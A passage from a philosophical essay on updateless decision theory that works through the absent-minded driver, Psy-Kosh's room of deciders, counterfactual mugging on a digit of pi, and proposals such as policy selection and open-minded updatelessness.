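Only Meacham's theory and FDT require her to pay in both cases, because they judge her choice by what she *would* have bound herself to do. The designer asks the same question, and it has an answer even if nobody considered it at the time. But she may not have actually made that commitment, and if her past self intended to keep the money, it is hard to see how keeping it would betray that self.

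The same difficulty arises with Bomb in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. One participant observes that even a selfish person, before opening their eyes, would want to bind themselves to take Left. Another replies that such a person could say that, "given that no binding commitment was in fact made," it is rational to take Right. The second participant does not know how to answer this, except by showing that such selfish values are mistaken. Adopting an updateless policy after seeing the bomb doesn't help someone who cares only about people who failed to commit and then saw a bomb, because the best policy for those people is to take Right.

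The essay's author could answer that readers can make the great commitment today, before they meet any predictor. The author adds that almost nobody needs to worry about predictions made before they commit, since no one has been modelling us closely enough to tell whether we would. This is good advice for an earlier self, but it does not help someone who has already missed the chance.

Even if the agent did commit to taking Left, the commitment either makes taking Right psychologically impossible, as it seems to for the essay's narrator, or leaves the agent able to take either box. If taking Right is impossible, the earlier self gets what she wanted, but that doesn't make the act rational. Parfit discusses a man who cannot hand over the coconut, and points out that the strength of his disposition may excuse him without showing that he acts rationally. If the agent can still take either box,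 it needs a reason to take Left. The earlier self preferred Left because a bomb was so unlikely, but the agent can now see one.

The argument from loyalty has a further problem, because the person who receives a promise can usually release the one who made it. The earlier self would surely release her later self if she could see the bomb, but the predictor would foresee this and plant the bomb. Gauthier's revised view has the same problem in Bomb. It lets the agent abandon a disposition once she sees that it has failed, but the predictor would expect an agent who would abandon Left in that case to take Right. To benefit from the policy, the earlier self must therefore leave her later self no way out, even though she would want to release her.

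## One choice made at several points: the absent-minded driver and the room of deciders

The rescued traveller and the agent facing the bomb know exactly where they are, and that knowledge makes the earlier plan look bad. A driver who has lost track of where he is can also come to doubt his plan, even though nobody predicts what he will do and he learns only what he expected to learn. His case tests whether an agent that updates correctly would reach the designer's verdict.

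Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). He sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

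He therefore can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by randomising afresh at each exit. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest where 4 − 6p = 0, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, and it is worth 4/3.

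Now he reaches an exit. On this plan he comes to the first exit on every trip and to the second on two trips out of three, so three fifths of his arrivals at an exit are at the first one. Suppose he gives that possibility a probability of 3/5 and reconsiders his plan. If he continues with probability p from here on, he expects

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (p + 4(1 − p)).

His old plan of p = 2/3 scores 1.6 on this formula, but p = 1/3 scores the maximum, 1.8, so he seems to have a reason to exit more often. Yet in the bar he could have calculated that continuing with probability 1/3 is worth only 1.

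The driver wouldn't stick with 1/3 either. A driver who had planned to continue with probability 1/3 would reach the second exit less often, would therefore assign probability 3/4 to being at the first exit, and would now prefer to continue with probability 1/2. The only plan the driver wouldn't revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when evaluated in the bar.

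Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical because two plausible principles conflict. The first is that the driver should keep to his plan unless his information or preferences change, and he learns nothing new by reaching an exit, since he always knew he would reach one. The second is that he should maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs.

### Choosing for one exit or for both

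Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. In the calculation that led to 1/3, the driver chooses for both exits at once. In their view, he can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, and must take his behaviour at the other as given.

Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Exiting now gets him 0 if he is at the first exit and 4 if he is at the second, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first exit is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because he will take the second exit with probability 1/3. Continuing from the second gets him 1, so continuing is also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan he made in the bar.

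Piccione and Rubinstein had given the same calculation, but they did not accept it as the only reasonable way to think at an exit. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics from the same year, they ask why a driver who changes his mind now should not treat that as evidence about what he will do at the next exit, where his circumstances will be identical. This is a good question, but a CDT driver can admit that his present choice is evidence about his later one and still ignore it, since it doesn't cause the later one.

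Their reply also describes a variant in which the present choice does cause the later one. A program computes the driver's probability of continuing. At each exit he may accept its answer or replace it with a program that continues with some other fixed probability for the rest of the trip. Suppose the program continues with probability 2/3 and its replacement with probability 1/3. To a driver who thinks he has never replaced the program, replacing it is worth 1.8 and accepting its answer is worth 1.6. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the plan made at the bar fails this test.

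But the new option also changes the planning problem. If the driver knew about it while still in the bar, he would want to replace the program a quarter of the time. That plan is worth 1.375, slightly more than 4/3, because it makes him more likely to leave at the second exit than at the first. The designer and the driver therefore both want the program replaced some of the time, so the variant doesn't show a conflict between them.

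Another worry is that the driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 when he reaches an exit, even though he was certain to reach one. *The Forgetful Passenger*, also by Aumann, Hart and Perry, has an example that helps explain the rise. At the start of a journey, a passenger may buy a $30 lottery ticket with a one in four chance of winning $100, so the ticket loses $5 on average. Half the journeys end there. On the other half, he is offered another $30 ticket at a later stop, this time with an even chance of winning $100, so it gains $20 on average. If he can't tell the two stops apart, he should buy at both, for an expected gain of −$5 + ½ × $20 = $5. So he would refuse the ticket if the only offer came at the start, but he accepts whenever he finds himself at a stop. A designer who knew how often the offers would come would tell him to do the same.

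### Why the plan passes

The driver's calculation at the exit matches his plan in the bar because of a general result. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, using a rule for self-locating belief called generalised thirding. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty is woken once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't remember earlier wakings. Thirders say she should give heads a probability of 1/3 on waking, since a third of all expected wakings follow heads. Halfers say she should stay at 1/2, because she was certain to wake either way.

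Under generalised thirding, the agent's credence in being at a given point is proportional to the expected number of times its policy takes it there. The driver used this rule to get 3/5. Under CDT, a policy is then acceptable if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere else could not raise its expected payoff by acting differently at the present point. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable.

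The result, which Piccione and Rubinstein proved for forgetful agents, is that every ex ante optimal policy is acceptable to CDT with generalised thirding. The driver's case shows why. If he expects to continue with probability p at the other exit, the advantage of continuing over exiting now is

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p).

The numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p², the plan's value as judged in the bar. The denominator is the number of exits the driver expects to reach. When an agent changes its policy very slightly, almost all the effect comes from trips on which its act differs at only one point, because differing at two is much rarer. CDT adds up the effects of a change at each single point, and thirding weights them by how often the agent is there, so the sum always has the same sign as the slope. At the best policy no small change helps, so deviating at a single point doesn't help either.

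CDT must be paired with thirding to endorse the plan the driver made at the bar. A driver who reasons like a halfer notes that all three possible trips include at least one exit, so seeing an exit leaves their probabilities unchanged. He then divides each trip's probability equally among the exits he reaches on it. Under the plan, this gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so CDT tells him to depart from the plan.

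Halving works well for a driver who uses EDT and treats his present choice as settling what he does at both exits, because he then values a policy of continuing with probability p at 4p(1 − p) + p², as he did in the bar. If he uses thirding instead, trips that pass both exits count twice, and he maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). The table gives the resulting chance of continuing and how he would have valued that policy in the bar.

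| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses for the present exit only (CDT) | 2/3, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| Chooses for both exits at once (EDT) | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 2/3, worth 1.33 |

The driver can account for how often he chooses either in his credences or in what he takes himself to be choosing. He reaches the designer's answer if he does so in exactly one of these places.

### Bad policies can pass too

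The best policy is always acceptable under CDT with thirding, but worse policies can be acceptable too.

Suppose that at every exit someone offers the driver a payoff of 1.5 to end the trip there. In the bar he would plan to accept, since he expects only 4/3 from the drive without the offer. If he expects to accept, he knows that any exit he reaches must be the first. Refusing would then give him a 2/3 chance of reaching the next exit and accepting there, which is worth 1, so he accepts. But if he expects to refuse, he values going on at 1.6, so he refuses, even though the designer would prefer that he accept. CDT therefore permits both policies. Adding a small chance of accepting would make the policy of refusing worse, so only a large change would improve it. CDT doesn't find that improvement because it considers the choice at only one exit at a time.

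The bomb case had the same feature, since the chance that it was a simulation gave the agent a reason to take whichever box it already expected to take. An agent that updates correctly has a reason to keep the designer's policy if it already has it, but may have no reason to change a worse one.

Finding the best policy can also be very hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that it is NP-complete to tell whether some policy reaches a target value or every policy falls short of it by a set margin, so no known algorithm does this quickly in all cases. Optimisation algorithms are better suited to finding policies acceptable to CDT. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), these are exactly the policies that meet the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, and some learning algorithms converge to them. A designer may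 therefore have to settle for a policy that no small change would improve.

### Treating a predictor as another exit

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same method can reconcile CDT with the designer when there is a predictor. In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box and a predictor who is right 75% of the time, the designer values taking one box at $750,000 and taking both at $251,000, a difference of $499,000.

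We can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. On tails she runs a simulation of the agent and fills the box if it takes one box, and on heads she fills the box at random. In an average run the agent then chooses one and a half times, once in reality and half a time in simulation. Thirding gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, so taking one box gains

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

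This is the designer's $499,000 divided by 1.5. We could equally assume that the predictor always runs a simulation but copies the simulation's choice imperfectly. The agent would then give itself an even chance of being simulated and compute a gain of $249,500, which is $499,000 divided by 2. The choice of model changes the agent's credences but not which policies it accepts.

The general version doesn't require simulations. It starts from a function that describes how the predictor, or anything else that depends on the agent, behaves under each of the agent's policies. The agent then gives more credence to being at a point where that dependence is strong, and takes into account that its act may carry over only imperfectly. Every ex ante optimal policy is acceptable to CDT under this rule if the function is differentiable, so that a very small change in the agent's policy has a roughly proportional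 effect on what depends on it. If the function is continuous but not differentiable, simulations can still approximate the problem ever more closely, and some of the policies acceptable to CDT then approach the designer's best ones.

The converse fails here as well, sometimes spectacularly. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who wakes twice with no memory of the other waking and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each waking with probability

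F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave this way if, at each waking, she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There are therefore six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. Her policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

CDT accepts three policies. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy and is worth about 2.19. Always defecting is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth about 1.68, the lowest value of any policy. Dorothea accepts this last policy because the value curve is flat there, as it is at 0.88.

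Some of the method's conditions can't be relaxed. The agent must be able to randomise, and the things that depend on the agent must randomise independently each time they act. The dependence must also be continuous, which it might not be if a predictor reacted sharply to the slightest randomising. For such cases Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule for self-locating belief always makes the best policy acceptable to CDT. They count a rule as reasonable if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, treats the agent's act as making the same act likelier in that copy, and gives no credence to being at points the policy could never reach.

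The method also handles agents that make different observations, but its drawback becomes clearer. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails would have to assign a probability of ½ to being part of Omega's prediction after heads. The expected gain from paying is then ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, which matches the designer's figure. To get this result, the agent has to doubt that the coin it sees is really showing tails, even if Omega predicts without simulating anyone.

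Cooper and colleagues suggest a reason for such doubt. An agent should treat a perfect prediction of itself as a copy if what it identifies with should depend only on how a thing behaves or functions. They also say openly that they are looking for beliefs that *justify* good policies. This makes the result weaker evidence about predictors than about the driver. The driver really is at one of two exits, and he would count them the same way even if he had no decision to make. The agent that sees tails has to adopt a contested view of what it is, and someone who rejects that view will think the beliefs were chosen to fit the designer's conclusion.

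### The room of deciders

A puzzle from the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh shows that the driver's difficulty can arise even when everyone knows who they are, so it does not depend on self-locating belief.

Ten people sit in separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, the organiser picks one of them at random to be a decider. On tails, nine of them become deciders. Each decider knows that she is one, and must answer "yea" or "nay". If the answer is yea, a charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If it is nay, the charity gets $700 either way. All ten care only about the charity and reason alike, so the deciders will give the same answer.

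Before the toss, yea is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550 and nay is worth $700, so all ten would agree to say nay.

One of them then learns that she is a decider. She had a 10% chance of becoming one on heads and a 90% chance on tails, so her probability of tails rises to 0.9. Yea now seems to be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, against $700 for nay. If every decider acts on this calculation and says yea, the charity gets $150 less on average than if nobody had updated.

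Her probability is correct. Over many games, nine tenths of deciders are in games where the coin landed tails, and a decider who bets on tails at those odds will break even. She also can't argue, as the halfer does, that she was bound to see what she sees, because she might not have been a decider.

Her mistake, if it is one, is to credit herself with the whole donation. A commenter on *SUDT* suggests, about a similar case, that a decider should count herself as only partly responsible for the outcome. On heads she is the only decider, but on tails she is one of nine. If she takes credit for a ninth of the donation on tails, she computes

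- yea: 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9 = $110
- nay: 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $700/9 = $140

and says nay. These are the designer's figures of $550 and $700 divided by 5, the expected number of deciders. Updating made tails count for nine times as much as heads, and dividing responsibility removes that factor.

Changing the donations shows when the division is appropriate. Suppose each decider has a separate charity that receives the stated amount for her answer. Before the toss, yea is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × 9 × $1,000 = $4,550 in total, and nay is worth ½ × $700 + ½ × 9 × $700 = $3,500. The designer wants yea, and so does a decider who compares $910 with $700. Her original calculation is right for this problem because nine deciders bring in nine donations, whereas in Psy-Kosh's problem they bring in one.

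A CDT decider, however, considers what difference her own answer makes instead of dividing responsibility. That difference depends on what happens if the deciders disagree. Suppose the charity then gets nothing. If she expects the others to say yea, yea is worth $910 and nay is worth only $70, because saying nay ruins the donation on tails. If she expects them to say nay, nay is worth $700 and yea is worth $10. CDT therefore accepts either answer when she expects the others to give it too. As with the driver who had the offer of 1.5, CDT lets the group keep the better policy but gives it no reason to leave the worse one.

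*SUDT* gives an example with higher stakes. Omega gathers a million people and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks everyone to choose H or T. If it lands tails, Omega asks only one person. Humanity survives if everyone says H on heads, or if the one person asked says T on tails. Anyone Omega asks should be about 1,000 to 1 confident that the coin landed heads, yet a policy of saying T saves humanity 999 times in 1,000, while a policy of saying H saves it only once.

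Benja calls this a "probably counterfactual mugging", because the benefit of saying T lies in worlds that are very unlikely, but still possible, given that you were asked. In most of those worlds, Omega asked somebody else. Benja argues that this person reasons just as you do, so your reasoning matters there even though Omega didn't ask you. This gives the same answer as dividing responsibility, but by keeping the prior unchanged. Dividing responsibility seems easier to accept, because the decider can still believe what her evidence supports and only has to avoid treating a shared result as hers alone.

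### Counting the same evidence twice

An agent that uses EDT and updates can make the same error with ordinary evidence. Suppose you assign a mathematical statement a probability of 50% and check it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator says the statement is true. Someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it isn't. Since you should now be 99% confident, the bet seems terrible.

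But suppose the universe is so large that it contains many copies of you making the same check, say 100, and you care equally about money won by any of them. If the statement is true, about 99 of the copies see the answer "true", and if it is false, about 1 does. Those who see "true" all choose as you do. An EDT agent that has updated therefore values taking the bet at

0.99 × 99 × $1 − 0.01 × 1 × $1,000 = $88.01

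and accepts. By the prior, the same policy is worth ½ × $99 − ½ × $1,000 = −$450.50.

The agent has counted the calculator's reliability twice, in the probability of 0.99 and again in the number of copies that see "true". It would therefore risk up to $9,801 to win $1, when the evidence supports risking only $99. Counting the reliability once, in either place, is enough. An agent that updates and considers only its own bet expects to lose $9.01, so it refuses the bet. An agent that keeps its prior and adds up the results for all the copies also refuses.

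The critic who constructed this bet concludes that an EDT agent should not update before it calculates expected utility. On this view, updating describes what happens inside the calculation, when the agent adds up the results for everyone who shares its observation. Anyone can still say that the statement is probably true, but the agent should not use that probability in a sum that already accounts for the evidence.

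Anyone who both updates and uses EDT can also accept bets that together guarantee a loss. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 on average. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she is a thirder who uses EDT, she expects to make the same choice both times she wakes after tails, so she values accepting at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67. She therefore accepts every bet, and loses $2 whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19) or tails (−$14 + $12).

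A 2024 defence of updating accepts these calculations but denies that they show a mistake. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she sees that taking all the bets guarantees a loss and commits to refusing the later ones. An updating EDT agent can do this because committing is the best act available to it at the time. If she can't bind herself, she can no longer undo the Sunday bet when she wakes. She thinks tails is likely and expects to win on both wakings if the coin landed tails, so the bet she is offered looks good. The combination of bets is bad, but that doesn't show that the last bet is bad once the others can't be undone.

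Another objection in the defence is to choosing beliefs by how well they work with a decision theory. It would be strange if someone's uncertainty about whether EDT or CDT is right determined how likely they should think tails is. It would be stranger still if the answer depended on how selfish they were. It would here, because an agent that cares only about its own winnings doesn't count its copies' bets. The defence also includes the argument that EDT agents who don't update in this way can be led into a sure loss too, for example when their choices match although their situations differ in some irrelevant detail.

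This is a good reply to anyone who infers from Beauty's losses that thirding is *false*. A decider in Psy-Kosh's problem has a faultless belief about the coin and can still cause a loss by acting on it wrongly. But the same example suggests that Beauty could keep her belief and change how she uses it. The defender resists this because they find it natural for an agent to act both on how likely things now are and on everything its choice is evidence for. That combination counts the evidence twice, and a reader who doesn't already find it natural has little reason to prefer it.

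The defence is less useful to a designer. Its central claim is that the perspective from before the evidence arrives is irrelevant to someone who no longer has it, or never did. The designer does have that perspective, and would not build an agent that expects to gain $88 from a policy that costs its copies $450 on average.

### When the choice affects whether anyone is there to choose

In all these cases, someone faces the choice whatever the policy is. Benja's defence of *SUDT* also relied on cases where the choice affects whether the chooser exists.

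Suppose Omega has kept you asleep until 2100 and now wakes you to explain your situation. Humanity has either flourished or died out, and each was equally likely. Omega hands you a button in only two cases: humanity flourished and it predicted that you would press the button, or humanity died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. Omega has handed you the button, and pressing it would hurt you and do nothing else.

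Let humanity's flourishing be worth 1,000 and the pain cost 1, and let Omega be right 99% of the time. An agent that updates on having the button, separately for each policy, computes

- press: 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989
- don't press: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

and presses, as if it could rescue humanity from something that happened long ago. By the prior, humanity flourishes half the time under either policy. Pressing is worth 499.5 and not pressing 500, so the designer wants the agent to leave the button alone.

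The case resembles the AI trader and the honest researcher in the opening section, where paying was evidence against a scandal but could not prevent one. The case counts against updating the way EDT does. An updateful CDT agent sees that pressing causes only pain and agrees with the designer.

The evidential agent would still press the button if it kept the prior but didn't care about worlds in which nobody hands it the button. Suppose every such world has the same value c. Pressing then scores 494.5 + 0.5c and not pressing scores 5 + 0.5c. Pressing scores higher whatever c is, because the agent gets the button half the time under either policy. Its policy affects only which worlds it gets the button in, and an agent with these values prefers to get it when humanity has flourished. Someone could have such preferences, but they would be odd for a person who claimed to care about humanity.

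In other cases the right choice depends on the value of c. Suppose that Omega creates the agent only if it predicts, without error, that the agent will press, and that the life of an agent that presses is worth u. A policy of pressing is worth u and a policy of refusing is worth c, so the agent should press only if u is greater than c. Benja objected to c as arbitrary. For the designer, though, c is the value of a world in which this agent never exists, and someone deciding whether to build an agent that gets itself created needs a view about that value.

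## When the designer knew less: a bet on a digit of pi

In every case so far, the setup includes the probabilities the designer needs, such as a fair coin or a predictor known to be right 99% of the time. A variant of counterfactual mugging leaves them out. Instead of tossing a coin, Omega looks at the trillionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on an even digit. The designer has not computed the digit and gives each parity a probability of 50%, but the agent has computed it and found that it is even.

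A policy of paying is still worth $4,950 by the designer's probabilities. Those probabilities are reasonable only if Omega did not pick a digit it already knew to be even. Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, suggests that Omega could ask the agent for a random number before explaining the game, and then use the digit of pi at that position.

But here the designer assigned 50% to a digit that could not have been different. With enough computing time, the designer could have calculated it without observing anything about the agent's surroundings, and would then have wanted the agent to refuse.

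### Is an uncomputed digit as good as a coin?

A designer who has to finish the program today and can't compute the digit has the same reason to make the agent pay as in the coin case. The agent can also benefit in the actual world. Suppose Omega makes the offer every day with a new digit and predicts each answer separately. About half the digits will be odd, so an agent that pays when asked gains about 365 × $4,950, or $1.8 million, in a year. An agent that computes each digit and refuses whenever it is even gains nothing.

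The coin and the digit are also more alike than they look. Nesov's coin was deterministic, so someone who knew its starting position and the laws of physics could have calculated that it would land tails. The remaining difference is that the coin could have started in a different position, whereas the digit could not have been different.

That difference matters to an agent that pays for the sake of other possible worlds. One reader would pay after a coin toss but leans toward refusing when the bet is on a digit of pi, because a universe with a different digit would be inconsistent with other things the reader knows.

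It is also unclear what the designer's calculation means. The $10,000 is what Omega would pay if a false mathematical statement were true, and there is no agreed way to evaluate such conditionals. In 2023 Wei Dai listed this among the problems UDT leaves open, asking how to define conditionals about logical facts and whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions. He also asked how people should reason about correlations between their own decisions and those of others. UDT treats this as a well-defined mathematical problem, but people have no mathematical description of themselves to work from.

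The designer can set part of this aside. People bet on unfinished sums without believing in worlds where arithmetic is different, and as far as the designer has worked out, the digit could still be odd or even. The agent has finished the calculation and knows which it is, so it needs a reason to act on preferences the designer formed without knowing.

A commenter on Soto's essay proposes that an agent should update on its computations but not on its observations. Such an agent would pay after the coin toss and refuse after computing the digit. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would forgo the $1.8 million from fresh digits. The commenter accepts this loss because such offers should be rare and an agent that expected them could commit in advance.

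Soto, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, replies that there is no sharp line between what we learn by calculating and what we learn by observing. An agent that looks up the digit in a published table, for example, has learned some mathematics by observation. The commenter answers that one can draw the line inside the machine, by separating its input channel from its internal calculations. This rule is definite, but under it two agents with the same evidence might treat the same digit differently because one calculated it and the other read it.

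### How much mathematics belongs in the prior?

A designer may know the tenth digit of pi by heart, can quickly look up the hundredth, and would need serious computing power to find the trillionth. No designer who knows that the tenth digit is odd would build an agent that pays $100 because it is odd. But a designer who knew no mathematics could not work out that half of $10,000 minus half of $100 is $4,950. The prior therefore has to include some mathematics, and it is not obvious how much.

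In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposed a way to stop somewhere. His method uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. An agent that will run the inductor to stage n proceeds as follows.

1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage f(n), for instance the logarithm of n.
2. Using these early beliefs, it picks the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the beliefs at stage n and returns an act.
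3. It runs the inductor to stage n, gives the resulting beliefs to the chosen policy, and performs the act.

If n is a million and f is the natural logarithm, beliefs from about stage 14 determine how the agent uses its beliefs from stage 1,000,000. The agent pays Omega if the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). It can still use everything it learns later, but only in ways that looked good at stage f(n).

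The same method handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is better at mathematics than the predictor. The agent can compute the predictor's forecast, so it knows what is in the opaque box without looking and is tempted to take both boxes. An agent that chose its policy before it could do that computation takes only the opaque box, and the predictor can foresee this.

Demski also describes an agent made to plant flowers. Its creator gave it an arbitrary utility function but ran it only after checking that it would plant them. Planting lowers the agent's utility, but by less than never having existed would. To reach the designer's answer, the agent must choose its policy before it knows that it exists. If its starting beliefs include axioms about itself, or any sense data, it may already know too much to do this. So how much evidence to include in the prior is an open question,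 as it is for mathematics.

Demski calls policy selection a dirty trick because it gives no guidance on choosing f. With a slower-growing f, the agent pays in bets on easier digits, but it has to choose its policy using cruder beliefs. Stuart Armstrong suggested checking for muggings at the very beginning and deciding at once what to do about them. Demski answered that the earliest beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo later suggested adding a level, so that beliefs at stage f(f(n)) determine how to use those at f(n), which determine how to use those at n. Soto thinks that more levels only move the problem, because a state that has updated too little is too chaotic to trust, and one that has updated too much knows things it should have ignored. That seems right, since whoever sets f has to know in advance which knowledge will turn out to be harmful.

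### The same digit every day

Now suppose Omega returns every day and always uses the same digit. The agent pays $100 each time. After a year it has lost $36,500, and it has known since the first day that the digit is even and that it will never receive anything in return.

By the designer's prior, each of those payments was worth +$4,950, and the year's payments together were worth $1,806,750, the average of losing $36,500 if the digit is even and gaining $3,650,000 if it is odd. The agent's losses don't change the calculation, because the prior already includes the case where the digit is even. After fifty years the agent will have paid $1,825,000, and by that prior the next day's payment will still be worth $4,950.

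Demski uses a weekly version of this case to make readers doubt that they should keep paying, but it works less well as an argument. Commenters pointed out that the repeated game is much like a single one in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and one of them was happy to pay for fifty years in return for an even chance of a hundred times as much. Since the agent learns nothing relevant after the first day, anyone who thinks the first payment was right needs another reason to stop. Demski accepted that the case persuades mainly those who already agree with him.

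His other example, about learning, supposes that the agent's prior gives some probability to a Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone who would have been updateful on Earth. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and the reward is $10 million, refusing Omega has an expected value of $10,000 under the prior, while paying has an expected value of only about $4,945. The agent therefore refuses, although it has lived on Earth for years and knows that it isn't in Lizard World. An agent needs a broad prior to be able to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior also gives probability to many worlds like Lizard World.

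As with No-mega, some readers reply that worlds that reward refusing may cancel out worlds that punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he doubts that everything cancels. Another reader pointed out that updateful agents have the same problem. One might avoid apples all its life because its prior favoured a god who rewards this after death. But that agent can't rule out the god from what it knows. An updateful agent stops counting Lizard World once it has evidence that it is on Earth, while an updateless agent still gives it as much weight as before.

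### Changing the prior when something new comes to mind

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a family of proposals that allow some changes in an agent's probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. The name comes from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), which deals with possibilities the designer never thought of, rather than ones the designer thought unlikely.

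The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or drive on. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first and can predict her perfectly. He will swerve if she is disposed to drive on whatever happens, but he will drive on if she would swerve in response. She therefore resolves always to drive on, and it seems she will lose nothing by doing so.

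Then she sees him drive on, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be a crazy driver who never swerves. A *closed-minded* agent ignores this possibility, keeps to its plan and crashes. An *open-minded* agent asks what probability it now thinks it should have given to crazy drivers at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best with that prior. If c is the probability of a crazy driver, driving on is worth −10c and swerving is worth −1, so Alice should swerve if c is above 10%. If she decides c should have been 50%, driving on is worth −5, so she swerves.

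This is still not updating. Suppose Alice decides that c should have been 5%. Driving on is then worth −0.5, so she drives on, even though she can work out that she is about to crash. A normal driver would have foreseen her choice and swerved, so the man in front of her must be crazy. Open-mindedness protects her from a plan she would never have made with a fuller list of possibilities, but not from a gamble that was good beforehand and has since gone wrong, as it has for the agent facing the bomb.

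Open-mindedness also lets a normal driver exploit Alice. If he foresees that driving on will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he drives on, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent whose awareness can grow cannot both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following that policy, and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

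The proposal doesn't settle the bet on pi. The designer always knew that the digit might be even, so an agent that computes it learns something without becoming aware of a new possibility, and so under the proposal it still pays. Macé and colleagues set aside uncertainty about mathematics, and they leave open how to choose a prior once one has the full list of possibilities. They mention treating all hypotheses alike, favouring simple ones, and keeping the ratios between the probabilities of hypotheses one already had. Philosophers have objected to keeping the ratios, because a new idea can itself be evidence about the old ones.

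They would also like to let agents revise their priors after discovering better principles for choosing them. An agent that came to think a prior should include whatever mathematics it can compute would stop paying, while one that thought a prior should reflect what its designer could compute would keep paying.

### Making the agent face facts

In his 2024 defence of the open-minded approach, Demski tries to state what an updateless agent should eventually learn. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the probabilities it would have after n days of observations. He considers two conditions.

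*Learning-UDT*: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's choices are the best ones by Pₙ.

*Eventual learning*: on day t, the agent follows the policy that is best by the probabilities P₍f(t)₎, where f(t) keeps growing without limit.

When Omega uses the same digit every day, no agent can satisfy learning-UDT. Under P₀ the agent should pay every day, but under P₁, which includes the digit, it should never pay, and no way of acting can eventually agree with both. The condition can therefore hold only for priors and problems where what happens in one possible world eventually stops depending on what the agent would do in another.

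Eventual learning is easier to satisfy. Suppose the agent computes the digit on the first day, and on day t acts on its beliefs from day t/100, rounded down. If Omega uses the same digit every day, paying will never earn the agent money. The agent pays for 99 days, losing $9,900, then starts using P₁ on day 100 and refuses from then on. If Omega uses a new digit every day, the same agent always acts on beliefs that don't yet include that day's digit, so it keeps paying and collects its $1.8 million a year.

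By P₀, however, stopping on day 100 loses $4,950 a day, and an agent that foresaw stopping would want to rewrite itself to keep paying. Demski argues that UDT can depart from what is best in the actual world without a good reason, because a reason according to the prior need not be a good one. When we describe Omega's coin as fair, we assume that a prior of 50% is *correct* in some sense, even though each coin lands one way or the other. He suggests that a coin counts as fair if we can naturally see it as one of a sequence with about half heads and no pattern we could exploit. Fresh digits of pi pass this test as well as coins do, but a single digit used every day doesn't form such a sequence.

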